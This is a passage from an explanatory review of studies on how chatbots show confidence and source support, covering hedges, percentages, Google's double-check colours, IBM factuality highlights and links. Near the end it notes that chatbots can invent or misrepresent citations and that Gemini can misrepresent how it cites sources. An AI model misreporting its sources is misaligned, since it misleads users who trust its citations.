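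For words, sentences and passages, the ranking uses a small statistical model that combines six measures, including the highest token uncertainty, the length of the text and the gap between the most probable tokens. The researchers trained it on items from 120 answers that GPT-5.4 had labelled with the help of web searches. It estimates the probability that an item is supported by evidence, and the priority score is

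priority = 1 − P(supported)

On 30 other answers, the score had an AUROC of 0.726 overall but 0.650 for sentences. The priority of a relation between statements is instead a language model's confidence that the statements conflict.

Eighteen people tested U-Lens against a simpler display that used the same statistical model to label the support for each sentence low, medium or high. They had to check an AI answer before handing it to an imaginary teammate, and could make only five checks.

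| Average result | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on correct statements, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the handover note (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference in correct judgements. Nearly all the checks participants made with U-Lens were on real errors, but they still misjudged more than a quarter of the items they checked. Like the medical study, these results suggest that it is easier to find a doubtful claim than to determine whether it is true.

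The near absence of wasted checks is surprising, because only about 19% of the items used to test the statistical model were wrong, and a ranking with an AUROC of 0.726 should place many correct items near the top. Mei and colleagues selected the texts partly by their number of errors, and the explanations on the cards may have helped participants choose what to check. The experiment can't separate these influences, or show how much of the benefit came from smaller units rather than from the ranking or the advice.

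Participants took the tool's main recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks, but six of the 18 worried that concentrating on its suggestions would break up their reading or weaken their grasp of the whole text. One participant said they would never check a sentence that U-Lens had left unmarked, while another spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked parts. A participant in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which tested a tool for highlighting fallacies, similarly thought people might assume the unhighlighted text was fine. The paper suggests using fewer highlights and having people read the text before they see any, but it cautions that first impressions can be hard to correct.

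## Confidence labels, percentages and hedges in chatbot answers

A chatbot can also express its confidence in a whole answer with a label ("high confidence"), a percentage ("85%") or a hedge in the text ("I'm not sure, but..."). In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found that labels and percentages only slightly changed how people judged an answer. Hedges had clearer effects in other experiments, but they can lead people to reject correct answers.

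### Four meanings of "confidence"

Several of Warren's colleagues worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot. In March 2025 the team interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them designs for confidence displays. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they had different ideas of what that meant. Suppose that an answer makes 20 claims and carries the label "85% confident":

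| Reading of "confidence" | What 85% would mean |
|---|---|
| Chance of being right | Of 100 answers with this label, about 85 are right |
| Share of the answer that is right | 17 of the 20 claims are right and 3 are wrong |
| Fidelity to a source | The answer mostly matches its source, which may be wrong |
| Proof of checking | The system has already checked the answer |

Only the first reading matches what calibration tests measure. Someone with the second reading would expect three errors in every such answer, while someone with the fourth might not look for any. One interviewee explained high confidence as "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between readings during the interview. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is, but their answers show that people can misread even a perfectly calibrated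 percentage.

The team then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. They may distrust a chatbot's rating of its own answer, or not think to ask for one.

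### One screenshot for each of 5,151 people

In the experiment, each of 5,151 American adults looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. In the wrong physics answer, for example, the chatbot multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing by it.

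Some people saw only the answer, and some saw it with source icons. The rest saw one of four confidence displays: a small label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence. The researchers varied confidence independently of whether the answer was right. These are the average accuracy ratings, from 1 to 5, by people who saw a confidence display:

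| Answers | Rated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shown with high confidence | 3.77 |
| Shown with low confidence | 3.62 |
| Correct | 3.77 |
| Incorrect | 3.62 |

The displayed confidence influenced ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, but both effects were tiny. If the ratings followed a bell curve, someone who saw a correct answer would rate it higher than someone who saw an incorrect one only about 55% of the time, and the figure is the same for high versus low confidence. People may also have discounted some of the warnings because they didn't fit the question. For example, the physics question was about Newton's second law, but its low-confidence sentence was "There may be disagreement in the math world".

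The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that a confident error reduces trust more than unneeded doubt about a right answer does. But most of that difference comes from the error itself, since trust fell after wrong answers and rose after right ones. People who saw high confidence also didn't necessarily end up with less trust, because high confidence had generally given them a better first impression.

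The type of display mattered even less. Before learning whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot slightly more with a small label than with a percentage (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations). Once they knew, there were no significant differences between the displays.

These small effects come from judgements of a single screenshot, and no decision depended on those judgements. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might learn whether its "high confidence" label is reliable, much as participants in Unkelbach's experiment learned what pale and strong colours meant, but the screenshot experiment couldn't measure such learning.

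### Reading confidence from ordinary prose

Without a label, readers have to judge an answer from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these judgements with the models' own probabilities. They had 301 people each read 40 answers with explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and from GPT-4o mini for trivia questions. For the exam questions, the researchers used the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they used P(True), the probability the model gave to its own answer being true.

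One group of participants saw the models' normal explanations. Another saw explanations that the models had written under instructions to mention that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers used the second group's ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence:

| Source of the confidence estimate | GPT-3.5: ECE | GPT-3.5: AUROC | PaLM 2: ECE | PaLM 2: AUROC | GPT-4o mini: ECE | GPT-4o mini: AUROC |
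|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0.104 | 0.751 | 0.154 | 0.746 | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| Readers, normal wording | 0.264 | 0.589 | 0.291 | 0.602 | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 | 0.225 | 0.652 | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With normal wording, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities contained useful information. Wording matched to those probabilities closed about a third to two thirds of the gap in AUROC between the readers' judgments and the models' probabilities.

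The researchers tested matched wording by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to fit the model's confidence, so no participant used a chatbot that worked this way. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data. This probably makes the improvement look larger than it would be in practice. Still, when they averaged the GPT-3.5 results over all the cut-offs they had tried, the AUROC was 0.649 and the ECE 0.203, both better than with normal wording.

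People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the exam questions, possibly in part because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini, for example, was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of those used in the experiment. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would therefore have expected too much. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

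Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. People were least confident when they saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones (the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people used length as a shortcut for judging quality. They also suggest two reasons why the models' explanations sound too certain. Human raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on their ratings may encourage models to write them. And once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be an argument for that answer.

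Telling the models to sound unsure sometimes changed the content of their explanations as well as the tone. In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote that it wasn't sure the answer was A, the correct answer, and then ended with "The correct answer is [D]". Lower ratings for such explanations may partly reflect their muddled content. But the results were similar in a further experiment with 81 people, in which the models only rewrote their normal explanations to sound more or less sure.

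Better estimates of the models' accuracy didn't help people answer the exam questions. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right only 33% of the time. Most didn't know enough about the exam subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Hedges may be more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Of these, 290 also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random,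 so the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

| Estimate | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

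Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" made a significant difference on all four measures, while impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear" made no significant difference on any. But the two kinds of hedge differed significantly from each other only in how much people wished to use the system, so the evidence that first-person hedges improve accuracy more is weak.

It may seem strange that random hedges made people more accurate. They did so because they led people to check, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A further analysis separated the questions that the AI had answered correctly from the rest:

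| People's correct answers | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Both kinds of hedge helped people avoid the AI's errors but also led some to reject correct answers. Even with a hedge, about half accepted a wrong answer. People without the AI did better on those questions, with 64.7% correct.

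When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges said it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely than those who saw impersonal ones to blame the AI's own limitations (20.7% compared with 7.4%). A few people thought the hedges were there to avoid legal liability or to make the AI seem more human, and Kim and colleagues note that people who explain hedges this way may not become more careful.

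### How likely is "likely"?

People also disagree about how strong each hedge is. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely ?* (2022) describes an early survey by Sherman Kent, who asked 23 intelligence officers what probabilities they attached to phrases in intelligence reports and got varying answers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports figures from later research. In a 1967 study, "likely" meant 72% on average, and in a 1982 study, the middle half of the values for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. If a chatbot says its answer is "likely" right, one reader may therefore think it only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, while another may think it fairly safe.

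In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Terranova, Birch and Ross asked native speakers of seven languages to read answers with different hedges and give the lowest and highest probability that each hedge suggested. The average range was 22 percentage points wide in Italian, 23 in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities than most other groups to phrases meant to express high confidence. Each language had only seven to ten raters. The researchers also excluded people whose ranges were far from the intended meaning, so real readers may disagree even more.

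According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than a rare one. When events are equally common, people read it as a higher probability if the consequences are more severe. The same hedge could therefore suggest different levels of confidence in an answer about a cold and one about a rare disease.

People agree much more on the order of such phrases. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned numbers to 14 phrases, and as a group they gave higher numbers to phrases that expressed more confidence. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people's readings of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", overlap enough to support standard scales in medicine and intelligence work. Well-chosen hedges could therefore help readers rank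 answers by reliability, even if readers couldn't infer from them exactly how often each kind of answer is right.

Chatbots don't keep to five phrases, and small changes in wording can matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer, depending on how it began:

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
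| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) are multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 judgements. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained that way.

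### Numbers or words

Percentages avoid the ambiguity of "likely" and make it easier to compare answers. Testers can also check directly whether 80% of the answers marked "80%" are right. To test "probably" the same way, they would first have to decide what probability it stands for. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, although some found the percentages vague because they didn't know how the chatbot had calculated them.

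Kim and colleagues cite research showing that even experts often misread numerical expressions of uncertainty, and that people tend to find words more intuitive. Readers are also less likely to overlook a hedge than a number beside the answer, because the hedge is part of the answer itself. A number such as 83% may also look more precise than the underlying score is. When Terranova and colleagues compared four ways of getting confidence from models, the numbers the models stated were the worst calibrated. The models' hedges aren't a dependable warning either, since in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge.

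A display can combine words with numbers. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely ?* reports that this combination has helped people reason about probabilities. The words could also explain what the number refers to. For instance, "Fairly reliable: about 80% of answers like this one are right" would make it harder to misread 80% as the share of the answer that is right or as proof that the answer was checked. The 80% would still need to come from a calibrated score.

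### Erring towards low confidence

Because no confidence score is perfectly calibrated, designers have to decide whether a display should err towards showing too much confidence or too little. Warren and colleagues suggest too little, because people see following wrong advice as worse than ignoring correct advice. Their interviewees found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable. One said that a confident error would make them "very mad" and that they would "probably not use AI again."

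The price is that people reject more correct answers. Suppose that a share e of the hedged answers are wrong. Let g be the increase in the share of wrong answers that people reject because of the hedge, and l the increase in the share of correct answers that they reject. If accepting a wrong answer costs W and rejecting a correct one costs R, the hedge is worthwhile when

e × g × W > (1 − e) × l × R

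In the first-person group of Kim's experiment, g was 8.4 percentage points and l was 3.0. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the hedge is worthwhile when more than 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. For impersonal hedges, g was 15.2 points and l was 11.7, which raises the threshold to 43%. If only 10% of the hedged answers are wrong, accepting a wrong answer has to do at least 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one for first-person hedges to be worthwhile, and 6.9 times as much for impersonal ones. These thresholds are rough because the underlying estimates are uncertain. Extra hedges therefore seem to make more sense for questions about drug doses than for questions about house plants.

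This trade-off is much easier when the hedges fall on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 210 people, who read exchanges in which someone told an AI which puzzle piece to place. Three of the groups couldn't see the board but got a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen. In one group, the researchers added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. In another, hedges appeared whenever the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty was high.

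| Message from the AI | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges only on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

Hedges placed only on errors prevented many mistakes and did little harm. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty seemed to put people off more right moves than wrong ones, although the differences from the description alone weren't statistically significant. On these moves, the AI's uncertainty predicted its errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). More hedges of this kind would make people more cautious without helping them find the errors.

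Expressing low confidence can also make a system less appealing. First-person hedges in Kim's experiment made people less inclined to use the system. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that moderately confident wording led to more trust, more satisfaction and better task performance than wording that expressed high or low confidence.

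Designers also have a reason to show the calibrated number and let readers decide how careful to be. Suppose an answer has a 90% chance of being right, and checking it takes 5 minutes and always reveals an error. If a gardener would lose 20 minutes by following a wrong answer, the expected loss from not checking is 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes, so checking isn't worthwhile. A traveller who would lose 100 minutes has an expected loss of 10 minutes and should check. If a cautious designer lowers the displayed figure to 70%, the traveller still checks, but the gardener's expected loss appears to be 6 minutes, so the gardener checks unnecessarily.

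This argument depends on both of them reading 90% as the chance that the answer is right. If the traveller instead takes "90% confident" to mean that the chatbot has checked the answer, the calibrated number could lead to a missed train that a lower number might prevent.

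## Highlighting that reports source support: Google's double-check and factuality colours

Some displays show the result of a kind of check on a chatbot's answer, whereas "90% confident" usually doesn't mean that the chatbot has checked it. From September 2023, users of Google's chatbot Bard, which became Gemini in 2024, could press a button to compare an answer with search results. Parts of the answer then changed colour, depending on what Google Search had found. IBM researchers have tested similar colours that show how closely an answer agrees with a document. Readers can inspect the evidence behind such marks, which they can't do with a token probability. But a claim can match a source and still be false, and many people never open the links.

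### What the double-check colours meant

Google developed the feature because language models can't fully distinguish accurate from inaccurate information on their own, according to Manyika and Hsiao, in *An overview of the Gemini app*. Bard had previously offered a button that simply sent the user's question to Google Search. The new version went through the answer and looked for web content to substantiate it, as Pinsky (2023), in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*, explained at the launch. Users could click on a coloured phrase to see what the search had found. Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, a help page from 2024, defined the colours as follows:

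| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | Google Search found content that is probably similar to the statement |
| Orange | Google Search found content that is probably different, or nothing relevant |
| None | There was too little information to evaluate the statement, or it wasn't meant as a fact |

Orange therefore covered two very different results. When the newsletter Platformer tried the feature for *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* (2023), Bard wrote that the band Radiohead had won nine Brit Awards. The search results contradicted the sentence, and it turned brown, the warning colour at the time. The warning was correct, because Radiohead had never won a Brit Award. But a true statement could get the same colour if the search found nothing about it. Platformer described the colour as a sign of a likely mistake, which fits a contradiction much better than a search that found nothing.

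An unmarked sentence could be an opinion or a factual claim that the system couldn't evaluate. The feature also skipped code and some tables, so a table with wrong figures could stay unmarked. The check ran only when users pressed the button, so people who saw no reason to doubt an answer might never see the colours.

A green statement came with a link, but according to Google's *Release Notes*, the linked page had not necessarily informed Bard's answer. Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* warned that a page found as similar might contradict Gemini or be inaccurate itself. It advised users to read the page and its context carefully.

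Other descriptions made the feature sound more reliable. Google (2024) told business customers that it showed which statements were "corroborated or contradicted on the web", and a page on Google's safety website called it "built-in fact checking". The press used similar language, as in Axios' *Google's Bard launches fact-check features as AI race continues* (2023). Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page of advice for designers, presents the colours as a way to "express uncertainty visually". Readers could conclude from these descriptions that green meant someone had verified the statement or the model was sure of it, but the help page supports neither reading.

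### Why a match is neither confidence nor truth

Double-check started after the model had finished writing. A search engine looked for pages related to a statement, and a program then checked whether their content was similar to the statement. Google's help page doesn't mention token probabilities. If the colour depended only on the search, a statement would get the same colour whether the model had given its wording a probability of 0.3 or 0.99.

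Suppose that a chatbot writes two statements, one a popular misconception and the other a local fact that appears only in an old newsletter:

| Statement | Token probabilities | Search results | Colour | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A goldfish's memory lasts three seconds" | High | Many pages repeat it | Green | No |
| "The village library opened in 1931" | Low for the year | No page gives the date | Orange or none | Yes |

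The misconception matches many pages because people have often repeated it. That repetition can also lead a model trained on web pages to give it a high probability, so a web search is not a fully independent test of the model's answer. Counting the matching pages may not help, since twenty pages that copied one article provide no more evidence than the article. A search might also find a page that corrects the misconception, but Google's help page doesn't explain how the system chose between pages that disagreed.

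The true statement about the library fails the check because hardly anyone has written about the library. The year in the statement could also have a low token probability for the same reason, so someone who compared the two marks might wrongly think that they confirmed each other.

Green highlighting is evidence that a statement is true only if true statements turn green more often than false ones. Suppose 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones turn green. Green then multiplies the odds that a statement is true by four, so odds of 9 to 1 (a 90% chance) become 36 to 1 (about 97%). But if misconceptions about some subject turn green as often as true statements do, the odds stay at 9 to 1. Google's help page doesn't give these percentages, which users would need for the calculation.

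### IBM's factuality scores

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 208 IBM employees. The paper uses "factuality" to mean agreement with a source document assumed to be correct. An answer that repeated an error in the document would therefore get a high score.

In the first experiment, the one about Beyoncé's films described earlier, the researchers assigned the factuality scores by hand. In the second, 104 other employees saw an answer to either a medical or a human resources question. The researchers took a language model's answer that fully agreed with its source and edited errors into it. Software then scored each word or phrase by how similar in meaning it was to its counterpart in the original answer.

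This method needs a correct answer to compare with, so it wouldn't work for a chatbot's answer to a new question. Similarity in meaning is also a rough measure of agreement, since two drug names may be close in meaning when only one is right. The scores in the experiment were mostly high, and the researchers adjusted the colour scale to make the differences easier to see.

Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how easy it was to determine the answer's accuracy and how much they trusted the AI:

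| Display | Ease, first experiment | Ease, second experiment | Trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4.29 | 4.81 | 2.75 |
| Phrases, all coloured | 4.74 | 5.03 | 3.67 |
| Phrases, only low scores coloured | 4.53 | 4.58 | 3.38 |
| Phrases, with numbers | 4.38 | 4.51 | 3.55 |
| Words, all coloured | 4.72 | 4.23 | 3.34 |
| Words, only low scores coloured | 4.88 | 4.44 | 3.18 |
| Words, with numbers | 4.32 | 3.57 | 2.94 |

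As in the first experiment, nearly all the displays raised trust significantly, except for numbers on single words. In the first experiment, colouring every phrase and both ways of colouring words had made checking seem significantly easier than plain text did. No display did so in the second experiment, and two of the word displays made checking seem harder. Do and colleagues suggest that there were too many marks, since the answers had 17 or 39 marked terms, compared with 10 in the first experiment. Participants still preferred the version with every phrase coloured to all the others.

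These ratings don't show whether the colours helped anyone find errors. A display could make checking feel easier because people check less. Participants didn't have to mark or correct mistakes, and the researchers asked them how accurate the answer seemed only when it was shown in plain text.

The researchers also argue that the colours brought trust closer to the right level. People who had initially rated the answer as inaccurate came to trust the AI more, while those who had rated it as accurate came to trust it less. However, only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had rated it as accurate. People who give an unusually high or low rating also tend to give a more moderate one next time, so some of this change could have happened without the colours.

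### Removing doubtful text

A system that can identify doubtful text could also leave it out. Do and Geyer note that some programmers in the coding study wondered why an AI would highlight its own mistakes instead of hiding them. In Do and Geyer's own experiment, which found that hiding doubtful text led to more trust, 148 participants each answered questions after reading four AI answers.

The researchers illustrate the options with the sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", in which the move to Paris is doubtful. One version highlighted the doubtful part in orange, and another highlighted the rest in blue. A third cut the doubtful part and left "[..]" in its place. The fourth replaced it with the vaguer "moving to another country in the 1950s". Participants did not think that cutting the text or making it vaguer made the answers worse.

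The higher trust in these two versions may have been justified, because removing errors makes an answer more accurate. But the experiment used human judgements of which facts were wrong, and the researchers corrected the vague versions by hand. An automatic score would often remove correct text. In the *SpanUQ* test described earlier, cutting the most uncertain fifth of the claims would have removed more than twice as many correct claims as errors. Highlighting those claims instead would let the reader look them up and keep the correct ones. Vague wording can also still be wrong, as "in the 1950s" would be if the man moved in 1949.

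### Links as a reason for trust

The most common sign of source support is a link or a numbered citation. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested how links affect trust in an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants rated answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links increased both as much as valid ones did.

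People who saw AI answers with links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw answers without links. On average, though, they trusted answers with bad links as much as answers with good ones. Some may not have opened the bad links, and others may have opened them without changing their ratings.

The experiment also tested green and orange highlights. Li and Aral describe these as showing the model's confidence, although their explanation to participants used Google's wording for double-check, which refers to search results. Showing both colours lowered trust, and showing only orange lowered it more. The highlights also led people to click less and spend less time on the answers. In the vehicle study, by contrast, red marks led people to ask more questions, perhaps because they had to choose a vehicle and could easily ask the tool again.

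Colours lowered trust here but raised it in IBM's experiments, possibly because IBM's participants had the source document and could see that the colours pointed to real errors. Li and Aral's participants had no such document, so orange may mainly have given them a reason to doubt the answer. IBM's participants also rated the plain answer first, which could have affected their later ratings.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that showing sources raised trust in answers to factual or technical questions, but that people largely ignored sources when the question was subjective. Some participants also overlooked them when they felt they knew the topic well. Do et al. (2024) found that reference numbers and highlights linking an answer to its source raised trust, yet people rated both as worse than plain text for judging accuracy.

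Participants in Warren and colleagues' survey wanted to see sources. The researchers cite earlier work showing that chatbots' citations can misrepresent a source or point to one that doesn't exist, and evidence that people often don't open links. In one earlier study, people who checked sources were better at deciding when to rely on an AI's answer, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Another study suggests that people engage more with evidence they can open within the answer, such as in a drop-down panel, than with links to other sites.

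### What the reader can check

A mark based on sources can be wrong because the search missed the right page, the program misjudged the match, or the page is inaccurate. Someone who opens the link can check whether the page makes the claim, who wrote it and when, and may find a reason to distrust it. A token probability of 0.6 gives the reader no source to check. In the Radiohead example, a low probability for "nine" would have shown only that another word could easily have followed, while the search gave the reader evidence about the awards.

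Comparing an answer with a known document can be much more reliable than searching the web, as the underlines in the earlier study of creative professionals suggest. But checking that a quote appears in a document is a narrower task than checking whether a claim is true.

The facts in an answer can match its sources even when its conclusion is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that highlights facts an answer takes from the user's question. They had a second AI model rate each highlight on whether the fact was important and whether it matched the question. The model gave high ratings to 79.2% of highlights in correct answers and 73.0% in incorrect ones. Low ratings were more informative, going to 6.0% of highlights in correct answers and 13.8% in incorrect ones. The researchers suggest showing the ratings through the strength of the colour, but most highlights in incorrect answers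 would still look reliable, as "14" and "9" would in the earlier example of a wrong sum.

### Source marks in late 2026

Google has changed how Gemini presents sources. In April 2025, it began introducing a button that opens a list of them, according to Android Authority's *Gemini could clean up how it shares sources, similar to ChatGPT* (2025). By October 2026, Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* described this button and links within answers, but no longer mentioned double-check or its colours. In August 2026, Google's help centre index still had a heading beginning with "Double-check", but none of the pages under it was about the feature. It is unclear whether Google has removed double-check everywhere or only stopped describing it.

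The Sources button lists pages for readers to consult, but the links may relate to only parts of the answer. Unlike the orange highlights, they don't show which sentences a page contradicts. Some answers have no sources. Asking Gemini where a claim came from is unreliable, since Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it cites sources.

Warren and colleagues note that links are also common in ChatGPT and Claude. To check whether a linked page supports a sentence, a reader still has to open the page and compare the two.
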